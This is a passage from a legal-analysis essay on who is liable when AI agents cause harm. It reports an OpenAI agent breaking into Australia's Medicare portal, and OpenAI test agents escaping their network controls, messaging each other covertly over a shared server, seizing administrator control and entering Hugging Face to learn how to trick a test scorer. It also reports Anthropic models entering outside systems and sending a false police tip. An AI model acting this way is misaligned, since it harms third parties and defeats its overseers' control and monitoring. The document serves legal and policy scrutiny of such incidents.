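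**Registration** would link each agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. AI Frontiers argues for agent identifiers tied to such records, and Shambaugh wants platforms to enforce them. Shambaugh needed only what *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls "thin" identity, which connects an agent's actions to a human, as opposed to "thick" identity, which distinguishes one agent from another.

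The owners most likely to cause harm are the least likely to register, and they can run OpenClaw at home with a model anyone can download. Platforms could block unregistered agents, but they would first have to tell agents from people. The surest way to do that is to make everyone prove who they are, which would also end anonymous contributions by humans.

A register may also add less than Shambaugh supposes. An American claimant can already sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to order a platform to hand over account records, although Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer an agent runs on is impossible. This process is slow and expensive, and a careful owner can defeat it, but that owner could probably avoid a register too.

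A deposit or compulsory insurance would make money available before anything went wrong, which helps if the owner can't pay or can't be found. A reader of The Shamblog proposed a small version, in which an agent would pay $100 in bitcoin with each code submission. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent might extort the money from someone.

Pricing is a more serious problem, because an insurer has to know what it is covering. MJ Rathbun's owner kept switching models, and the agent could rewrite its own personality. A flat deposit avoids that problem, but an amount that a hobbyist could afford wouldn't cover the losses from a ruined career. Ordinary liability insurance also pays only if the insured person is liable, so it wouldn't help a claimant who couldn't prove falsity or negligence.

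*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal personhood. Lawmakers create a fictional kind for companies, to organise liability among people. Humans have a legal identity that the law recognises rather than creates, and it brings basic rights such as life and due process. Alexander and colleagues think courts may be able to handle today's liability cases while treating AI as an object, but that some future systems won't fit that category.

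Corporate-style personhood would give Shambaugh a named defendant, but the agent might have no money and nobody to appear in court for it. Personhood could also create the liability shield that Desai and Riedl fear. An owner could leave $50 in the agent's account, take the agent's earnings, and tell claimants to sue the agent. Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay when they have left it without funds, but not often. A legislature could require the agent to hold enough money and keep the owner liable as well. The claimant would then rely on the deposit and the owner, and it's hard to see what personhood would add.

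Giving an agent a legal identity like a human's would create a different problem. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut MJ Rathbun down, and the account soon went quiet. If the agent had a right to life and due process, the owner might have needed a court's permission to shut it down.

A court can already act against property without treating it as a person. Alexander and colleagues describe actions *in rem*, which lawyers bring against a thing when its owner is unknown or absent, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). The judgment binds anyone with an interest in the thing and doesn't imply that the thing did anything wrong. A similar procedure might let a court seize an ownerless agent's cryptocurrency or take down its website. The only assets MJ Rathbun is known to have had were a blog and some accounts, so Shambaugh could have had the article removed this way but not received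 compensation.

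## An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal

The AI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 was known to belong to OpenAI, whose staff had given it its task and kept records of what it did. A prosecution would still be difficult, because the most relevant computer crime requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in.

### From a spending question to the prime minister's office

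Researchers use the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal to look up overall figures on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had asked an internal agent to find out about public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got past the access restrictions on the Medicare portal.

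On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, after a senator asked for them. Most of this timeline comes from these documents. The dates are in Australian time, so American accounts put the break-in on 18 June.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident while reviewing old runs |
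| 10 September | At 2.42 a.m. OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

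The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The government hasn't found any evidence of access to personal information either, and Albanese has called the direct effects minor. OpenAI's agents breached at least four Australian government websites, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

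### What people at OpenAI decided

Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes the model as having hacked the government "of its own volition". That fairly describes the harmful step, since nobody told the agent to break in. But people chose the research question, let an agent without the usual safeguards use the live internet, and decided how closely to watch it. Other staff had trained the model months earlier. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, finds the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous because developers build these models to overcome obstacles.

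These people may never have thought about Medicare. Responsibility for the decisions made after the break-in is easier to assign. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) separates the time OpenAI took to notice the break-in from the time it then took to tell anyone.

OpenAI didn't notice the break-in for 54 days, although it had the records. It found the break-in only in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that it began after its agents attacked several platforms in July. People can't reasonably be expected to read billions of logs as they come in, but somebody decided to run that many agents without a reliable way of spotting a break-in. Stone cites a New York Times report that the company ignored employees who had warned, months before the July attacks, that it wasn't monitoring its tests properly. If the report is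 right, OpenAI's failure to notice the break-in was partly the result of its own choices.

Humans alone caused the delay in telling the victim. OpenAI's security team knew about the break-in by 12 August and emailed Services Australia 29 days later, using an address meant for members of the public to report security problems. Stone points out that OpenAI has roughly 75 staff in Australia and a lobbying firm there, and that its representatives had offered to phone ministers' offices about other things. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the email arrived, though Marles said he didn't know what Altman knew at the time.

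In OpenAI's defence, it used the official address for such reports and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. Services Australia was slow to open the email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. But OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83 days after the break-in, which made up most of the 92-day delay.

In early September, OpenAI responded to questions about agents that had misused a German wiki by saying that AI companies had no "clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is a poor excuse for keeping quiet about a break-in at a government server, which looks like an ordinary security incident. It is a reasonable point about strange behaviour in a training run, especially when the behaviour doesn't resemble such an incident. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that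 it should have handled its response better.

The clearest evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew concerns the delay, which was apparently legal. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that notifying victims was currently at their discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The Straits Times reports that new laws already require firms in Australia to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. That rule evidently didn't cover a developer whose own agent was the intruder.

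### An offence that requires intent

The break-in itself looks much more like a crime. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer whom Information Age interviewed, couldn't say whether anyone had committed an offence, but gave unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant example. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, which carries up to two years in prison, a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant:

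- caused unauthorised access to, or modification of, data that an access control system protects;
- intended to cause that access or modification; and
- knew that it was unauthorised.

The first element may not be too hard to prove. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and whoever started the agent arguably did that. The portal's internal files would probably count as restricted data, though its public statistics wouldn't.

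Intention and knowledge are much harder to prove. The researcher wanted spending figures and, as far as anyone has shown, did not expect the agent to break in to get them. Recklessness isn't enough for this offence, but the Code treats a person as intending a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. That could apply to a manager who knew that an agent with this task would break into a protected server, but probably not to one who knew only that such agents occasionally did.

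The prosecutor also can't use the agent's apparent purpose, since the agent isn't a legal person. The prosecutor must prove the state of mind of the person or company that deployed it, which Hattie expects to be "very difficult" when the agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

### Finding a company's state of mind

Courts can convict companies of crimes that require intent. Traditionally, a court looks for a person senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will" and treats that person's state of mind as the company's. The House of Lords applied this rule in the English case of *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). It works for a small firm whose owner does everything, but larger companies can be harder to convict because the people at the top seldom know the details.

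Australia's Criminal Code has a broader rule. A company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can show this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or through the company's "corporate culture", which the Code defines as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or in the relevant part of it. To rely on culture, the prosecutor must prove either that it directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey that law.

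Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, so it's hard to predict how a court would apply them to OpenAI. The employees' ignored warnings would be the best evidence. Fortune (2026) also cites a report by researchers who found that the agents' activity on the German wiki stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities with links to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had probably discovered the activity and shut the agents down. The agents were still active on the wiki in June, so employees may have discovered this only after the Medicare break-in. If managers knew before the break-in that agents were misusing other people's websites, and carried on as before, a court might call that tolerance.

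OpenAI would reply that poor monitoring is different from a culture that tolerates hacking, and it could presumably produce policies forbidding staff to break into other people's computers. The second route might suit the prosecution better, because it depends on what the company failed to do. The prosecutor would still have to connect that failure to the law on unauthorised access, and general carelessness about safety might not be enough.

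The Code has another rule that fits these facts better, but it applies only to offences of negligence, and unauthorised access isn't one. Under that rule, a court can look at the conduct of many employees together and find the company negligent as a whole, even if no single employee was. Inadequate management, control or supervision counts as evidence of that negligence.

### Intent in the company's systems

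Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a way to find a company's intent without finding a guilty person. In her theory of "systems intentionality", a company shows its state of mind through its systems of conduct, policies and practices. Suppose the kitchen shop automatically rejects every customer's first refund request and pays only those who complain again. A court wouldn't need an email in which someone admits to wearing customers down, because the process makes little sense for any other purpose. If the shop keeps the process after learning of the harm, it's also difficult to believe that the harm was an accident.

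The High Court of Australia came close to this reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a case that the country's consumer regulator brought against a college. Students could pay for its courses with government loans, and recruiters had been signing up people who weren't suited to the courses or didn't understand the debt. The college's staff used to phone new applicants to check on them and, before the debt fell due, withdraw students who hadn't engaged with a course. It dropped both safeguards in 2015. Enrolments and revenue rose, and many people owed money for courses they never really started.

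All seven judges upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably. Two of them, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, drew on Bant's work in separate judgments. The court as a whole didn't adopt her theory as a general test of corporate intent. It didn't need to, because this was a civil case under a rule that doesn't require proof of intent. Some people at the college also knew what the safeguards were for when they removed them, and the court held a senior executive liable for his part.

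A prosecutor using Bant's theory against OpenAI would first have to identify the system. It could be the company's research operation, in which staff gave agents tasks and internet access and checked the records much later. That arrangement suggests the company wanted results and didn't look hard at how its agents got them. But unlike the shop's refund process, the arrangement made sense without any wrongdoing, so it's weak evidence that the company intended to break in.

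Alternatively, the system could be the agent itself. The agent tried different techniques, and when it could not reach one government body's data, it moved on to another. If a court treated that persistence as OpenAI's own, the company would have an intention that none of its employees had, which goes well beyond *Productivity Partners*. One run among billions is also hard to describe as a company's settled practice, although the break-in was hardly unique, since OpenAI has told dozens of third parties about unwelcome activity by its models.

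The timing helps OpenAI, because the Medicare break-in came before the July attacks that led the company to review its agents' behaviour. Bant's theory would be much more useful against a company that had found such break-ins and kept running its agents the same way.

### Whether to prosecute

Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales's AI institute, thinks Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and wants its officers held accountable. He told Reuters that a human who did such hacking would be prosecuted. McKay is more cautious, but worries that letting the incident go unchallenged would set a bad precedent.

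Walsh's comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law as it stands. A human hacker knows that the files are off limits, and the offence depends on that knowledge. Walsh also says that OpenAI could easily have prevented the break-in by disconnecting the computer from the internet, or at least by supervising the agent properly. This supports an accusation of carelessness, which the offence doesn't cover.

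In September Albanese said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. By November the Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Reporters asked Albanese whether this was because the company hadn't technically broken the law, and he didn't answer directly. Neither the police nor any regulator appears to have announced a case.

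### The law planned for 2027

The government ordered a rapid review, which several agencies carried out together. On 10 November it published and accepted all 18 recommendations but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The government plans to introduce an AI bill in parliament in 2027.

One recommendation is to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by an AI model it was responsible for developing. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

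Australia already has a law of this type. Under an offence introduced in 2024, a company is guilty if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to show that the directors knew about the bribe. A similar offence for AI would avoid most of the difficulty of proving intent, because the court would judge the company's precautions and wouldn't need to establish what anyone intended on 19 June. Ignored warnings about monitoring would then be central evidence.

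The government hasn't said whether the prosecutor or the company would have to prove whether the precautions were adequate, and the company would hold most of the evidence. It is also unclear whether the offence would apply to anyone other than the developer. This wouldn't matter in the Medicare case, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agent. But if a careless business gave another company's model far too much access, the offence might apply only to the model's developer, which had less control over what happened.

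The offence also might not apply to individuals. Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks it's almost impossible to fine such rich companies enough. Criminal liability would deter executives more, but what each of them knew would matter again, unless parliament made them liable for failing to supervise.

The bill would also address the silence after the break-in. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that AI companies would have to notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks and let outsiders assess their models. A new AI safety regulator could impose heavy penalties on companies that didn't comply. OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the bill, and both OpenAI and Anthropic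 had already told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

A reporting deadline would have addressed the 29-day delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email. If the deadline ran only from discovery, it would not have affected the 54 days before that, and it could even discourage companies from looking. The duty to maintain security controls therefore matters as much as the duty to report, provided it includes monitoring what agents do.

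Reporting also exposes a company to punishment, particularly if Australia creates the new offence. The review recommended exploring legal protections for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. Such protections are sensible for near misses, which outsiders would otherwise never hear about. They would be harder to defend if a company could keep evidence of a serious break-in from a prosecutor by reporting it. Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have breached the planned laws.

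A duty to notify the government would have been enough to inform the victim in this case, because the victim was a government agency. If an agent broke into a private clinic, the clinic would also need to know quickly so that it could fix the weakness.

### A false tip and a warning from Washington

The United States faced a related problem in October, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It warned that delayed notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

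A false tip makes prompt notification even more important. Services Australia could have discovered the weakness in its portal itself, but police who receive a plausible tip may have no way of knowing that software made it up. Until the company tells them, they may waste time on it or question an innocent person. Intent would be a problem here too, since making a false report to the police is generally a crime only if the person making it knows it's false.

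The White House issued its warning within days or weeks of the disclosure, while Australia's bill won't reach parliament until 2027. But the warning isn't law, and Stanciuc mentions no deadline or penalty in it. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, and it isn't clear that a lawsuit or a prosecution would succeed. The main US hacking law requires intent. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

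The American warning goes further than Australia's plan on one point, because it tells companies to put right the harm their models cause. None of the duties that So lists would make a company pay for the clean-up. Stone asked Australian officials what the Medicare investigation had cost in staff time and outside help, and nobody could tell him.

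## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face

About three weeks after the Medicare break-in, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the network controls around them and entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help with their assigned tasks. OpenAI has since published an unusually full account of what its staff knew beforehand. That knowledge is relevant both to the main US hacking law, which depends on what people intended, and to negligence, which depends on what they should have foreseen.

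The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce answers without properly solving the problems. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

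### What the staff knew

In the technical report it published in August, OpenAI says it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Staff had also given many agents the same login for an internal server that supplied software, and the agents began using the server to leave each other messages. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed these messages and saw that agents were reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.

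| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert led them to the test, where agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach further into the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of the server | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
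| 7 July | The server's maker now knew about the flaw, and staff had blocked it | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and stopped the test |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The two companies' findings matched | Disclosed the incident publicly |

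The worst of the break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

The advice of 27 June looks terrible now, but the on-call staff apparently didn't know that agents had taken control of the server the day before. The restart is harder to defend, because by 7 July staff knew about the takeover, and some had known for ten days that the agents were passing messages. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response weren't aware of the message board or of how much it mattered. The warning had reached people at the company, but not those who most needed it, so it would be unfair to put most of the blame on whoever was on call in June.

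OpenAI does have a reasonable case. A company can't design good safeguards without knowing what its models can do, and a test with every filter switched on wouldn't show that. After the July alert, OpenAI took the server offline, reported the flaw and removed the shared login from new runs. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert on 19 July, much faster than it told the Australian government about Medicare. It also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts. But Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public account of the June decision comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI also hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents, which would be important evidence of what its researchers wanted.

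Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three similar cases. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that several Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. A configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Anthropic's mistake may have been just as careless as anything OpenAI did, but the result is even harder to call intentional if its staff believed there was no connection.

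### A crime of intentional access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) protects almost any computer connected to the internet. Four of its offences could be relevant, and they differ in the state of mind they require of the defendant.

| Section | What the defendant did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Obtained information |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sent a program or command | Intentionally caused damage |
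| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Recklessly caused damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Caused damage and loss, whether or not the defendant was reckless |

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think section 1030(a)(5)(B) could apply to OpenAI. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk when it told a very capable model to exploit weaknesses, deliberately disabled the model's safeguards, and left it some connection to the outside.

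That may well be reckless, but the statute requires intentional access as well as reckless damage. Someone who recklessly leaves a gate open, so that their dog gets into the neighbour's house and breaks the china, has been reckless about the damage but hasn't intentionally entered the house. OpenAI's position looks similar unless somebody there meant the agents to enter other people's computers.

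Cohen and colleagues rely on two earlier cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeal court upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who had released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He had tried to limit the copying but misjudged it, and machines around the country stopped working. The court held that the government didn't have to prove he had intended the damage. He had intended the break-ins, though, because he wrote the program to get into computers he had no permission to use, even if he didn't know which ones it would reach. That makes the case less useful against the developer of an AI agent than it first appears, although the program did run without further direction from him.

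*Bowen v. Porsche* (2021) concerned a software update that Porsche sent remotely to its customers' cars, where it caused damage the company hadn't intended. A federal court in Georgia held that the car owner had adequately alleged the necessary intent, but this was an early ruling on whether the claim could proceed, before anything had been proved. Porsche had also meant the update to reach the cars. Like *Morris*, the case helps a prosecutor who can prove intentional access but not intentional damage, whereas in OpenAI's case intentional access is what's hard to prove.

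Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) is more cautious. The law firm thinks knowledge or intent will be hard to prove when an agent does something its operator neither anticipated nor authorised, though ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change that. It also discusses wilful blindness, which lets a court treat people as knowing something they deliberately avoided finding out. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must have believed that a fact was very probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert and seem to have misjudged it, which would not meet that test.

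A prosecutor would probably concentrate on the restart and look for someone who expected the agents to enter outsiders' computers and let the tests resume anyway. That person wouldn't have to be senior, because American federal law, unlike the Australian rules on corporate intent, can make a company criminally liable for a crime any employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. So far, nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI committed such a crime.

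Hugging Face could also bring a civil claim under section 1030(g), which is open to anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation. The usual threshold is $5,000 of loss in a year, including the cost of investigating an intrusion. Hugging Face had to review more than 17,000 actions, so its costs would probably exceed $5,000 easily. It would need to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such a claim could rest on recklessness or foreseeability, but it still requires a violation of one of the Act's offences, most of which require intentional access. The Act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software.

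In June 2026, about five weeks before the break-in, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA, along with laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". This includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The order could make an investigation more likely, but it doesn't make a conviction easier, because a president can't remove the intent requirement from a statute. By its own terms, the order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

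The United Kingdom may have a similar problem. Mishcon de Reya points out that the country's computer misuse law dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do this kind of harm.

### Whose permission makes access lawful

The CFAA also requires the access to be unauthorised, which raises the question of who can authorise an AI agent. A customer may let an agent use their account on a website whose owner objects. This happened in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the shopping assistant case. Amazon had told Perplexity before and after the assistant's release that it wasn't allowed on the site.

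In March 2026 the trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, because it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August because it found that the customer, rather than Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon's computers. It didn't hold that a customer's permission overrides a website's refusal.

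The judges were cautious partly because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might also have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a computer crime. Amazon can still restrict agents through the terms its customers accept, and the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does.

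The Ninth Circuit ruled differently in an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). It held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though its users had consented. A website's refusal can therefore override a user's permission, at least if the company behind the software is the one accessing the site. Who is accessing the site depends on how much control the company has, which can be difficult to establish. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's browser and sent back instructions, but the court in Perplexity's case didn't think this was enough by itself to show that Perplexity was accessing the site.

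On 18 August, Amazon asked for a larger group of judges to rehear the case, according to Yona. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stands for now, and the case can continue in the trial court, where Amazon could try to present better evidence of Perplexity's control.

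OpenAI couldn't use Perplexity's defence. It had built the agents, was running them itself and had set their task, so there was no separate customer who might have been the one accessing Hugging Face. It didn't have anyone's permission either. Some of the login details the agents used belonged to Hugging Face users who had accidentally left them where anyone could find them, but that didn't give OpenAI permission to use them. Still, treating the agents as OpenAI's tools doesn't prove that OpenAI intended the access, because nobody there is known to have sent an agent to Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's customers sent the assistant to Amazon on purpose.

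### Suing for carelessness

A negligence claim avoids this problem, because Hugging Face wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted or expected the break-in. It would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

**Duty.** American courts generally expect people to take reasonable care when their activities could injure someone or damage property. But the economic loss rule may block a claim for the cost of investigating a break-in. Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its property by running their own code on its live systems and altering a private code repository. It also has a closer connection with OpenAI's tests than most companies, because agents in other OpenAI runs had used its users' exposed credentials on its site on 13 and 26 May. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking those incidents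 to the July break-in, but they suggest that Hugging Face was a likely place for an escaped agent to go.

A claim for breach of contract may be simpler. OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer, and a hosting company's terms usually forbid customers from breaking into its systems. If OpenAI had accepted such terms, and a court treated the agents' actions as OpenAI's own, Hugging Face might not have to prove carelessness.

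**Breach.** A well-known way of thinking about reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is lower than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the tests off for another week would have cost OpenAI $200,000 and that a break-in would have cost outsiders $50 million. OpenAI should then have waited if the chance of a break-in was above 0.4%. On 7 July, two days after OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its servers, it would have been hard to argue that the chance was lower. Juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody knew the real numbers, but the formula shows why a small risk can justify an expensive delay.

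OpenAI would fairly reply that it had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the agents had looked for a way out, found one and shared what they learned, and they could do so again. OpenAI had also turned off the model's safeguards, so it relied entirely on the surrounding controls. It says its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. It may have had good reasons not to use all of them in a test, but one that only raised an alarm needn't have affected the results.

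OpenAI's monitoring is also hard to defend. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who is hardly neutral, told Fortune (2026) that constantly checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI could point out that Anthropic had also missed its own three break-ins, which is some evidence of what the industry considered normal. But courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for not giving them working radios, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

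OpenAI has tightened its controls since July. American courts generally don't let a claimant use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because that would discourage companies from improving. A claimant could still use OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in June against it.

To prove causation, Hugging Face would have to show that the break-in wouldn't have happened without the careless decision, which is easier for some decisions than others. If OpenAI had kept the tests switched off after 5 July, these runs couldn't have attacked anyone that week. If it had stopped the run on 27 June, it might only have found the takeover sooner, fixed the same flaw and restarted earlier. The shared login is an even less direct cause, because staff had removed it from new runs before the break-in. But OpenAI had trained the research model while its agents still had the message board and unintended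 internet access, so the model may have learned during that training to work with other agents in ways OpenAI hadn't planned.

OpenAI might also blame the agents' own choices, the users who exposed their credentials, or weaknesses in Hugging Face's security. If California law applied, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but not from blaming the users or Hugging Face.

### The plan or the kind of harm

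To be liable in negligence, a defendant generally must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, but not exactly how it would come about. A negligence claim would therefore not necessarily fail because no one could have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to find out how a test scorer worked. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords decided in his favour because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not.

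The rule has limits. In an example from the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, someone hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, and a broken toe isn't that kind of harm. So Hugging Face would have to describe the risk that made OpenAI's decisions careless and show that the break-in was an example of it. "Something may go wrong" would be too broad a description, and one limited to the agents' actual plan would be too narrow. A sensible description is that agents might leave their test environment and enter someone else's computers.

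The warning signs support this better the closer they are to July. A paper about ExploitGym, with authors from OpenAI and elsewhere, came out on 11 May. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, says the paper reported that GPT-5.5 had reached the goal in 210 tasks, but that only 120 counted because the model had used a different weakness from the one assigned in the other 90. A model can take the wrong route through a test without ever leaving it, so the blog post goes a bit too far in concluding that OpenAI had said the break-in could happen. There was better evidence around 26 May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. By 5 July, staff also knew that agents would take over a server that was in their way.

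OpenAI's staff apparently didn't yet know that an agent had broken into an outsider's computer. The Medicare break-in had already happened, but OpenAI didn't discover it until August. OpenAI could therefore argue that it knew of no example of this exact harm, but that argument relies partly on its not having read its own records, which contained one. Given the warnings staff did have, a jury could reasonably find that this kind of harm was foreseeable by the time of the restart. That finding would be much less secure if it depended only on what people knew in May.

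Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, proposes that courts make foreseeability easier to prove in cases where an autonomous AI agent injures someone. The abstract from the Institute for Law & AI sets out three parts:

1. Where the existing rules on foreseeability already favour claimants, courts should keep them.
2. In deciding whether a developer owed a duty at all, courts should stop examining the detailed facts of each case and use clear categories that favour claimants.
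3. In deciding whether the developer was careless, and whether the harm was too remote from its conduct, courts should go on examining the facts closely, so that liability doesn't spread too far.

Abungu reasons that AI systems are unpredictable because their developers put accuracy and efficiency ahead of predictability, and that developers shouldn't benefit from that choice in court. This is only partly convincing, because nobody knows how to build an equally capable model whose every step is predictable. The argument is more convincing when applied to OpenAI's more direct choices to train the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and then to test it without the usual filters.

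The second part of the proposal would mainly help someone whose claim might fail before a jury heard about the warnings. It wouldn't help Hugging Face, since the proposal covers only personal injury. It could matter a great deal if an escaped agent disrupted a hospital and a patient died.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if even reasonable care can't remove the risk. If OpenAI had monitored every agent and stopped the test at the first alert, but the agents had still broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would probably lose a negligence claim and have to cover its own losses. That possibility is the main argument for liability without fault.

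### Claims and investigations so far

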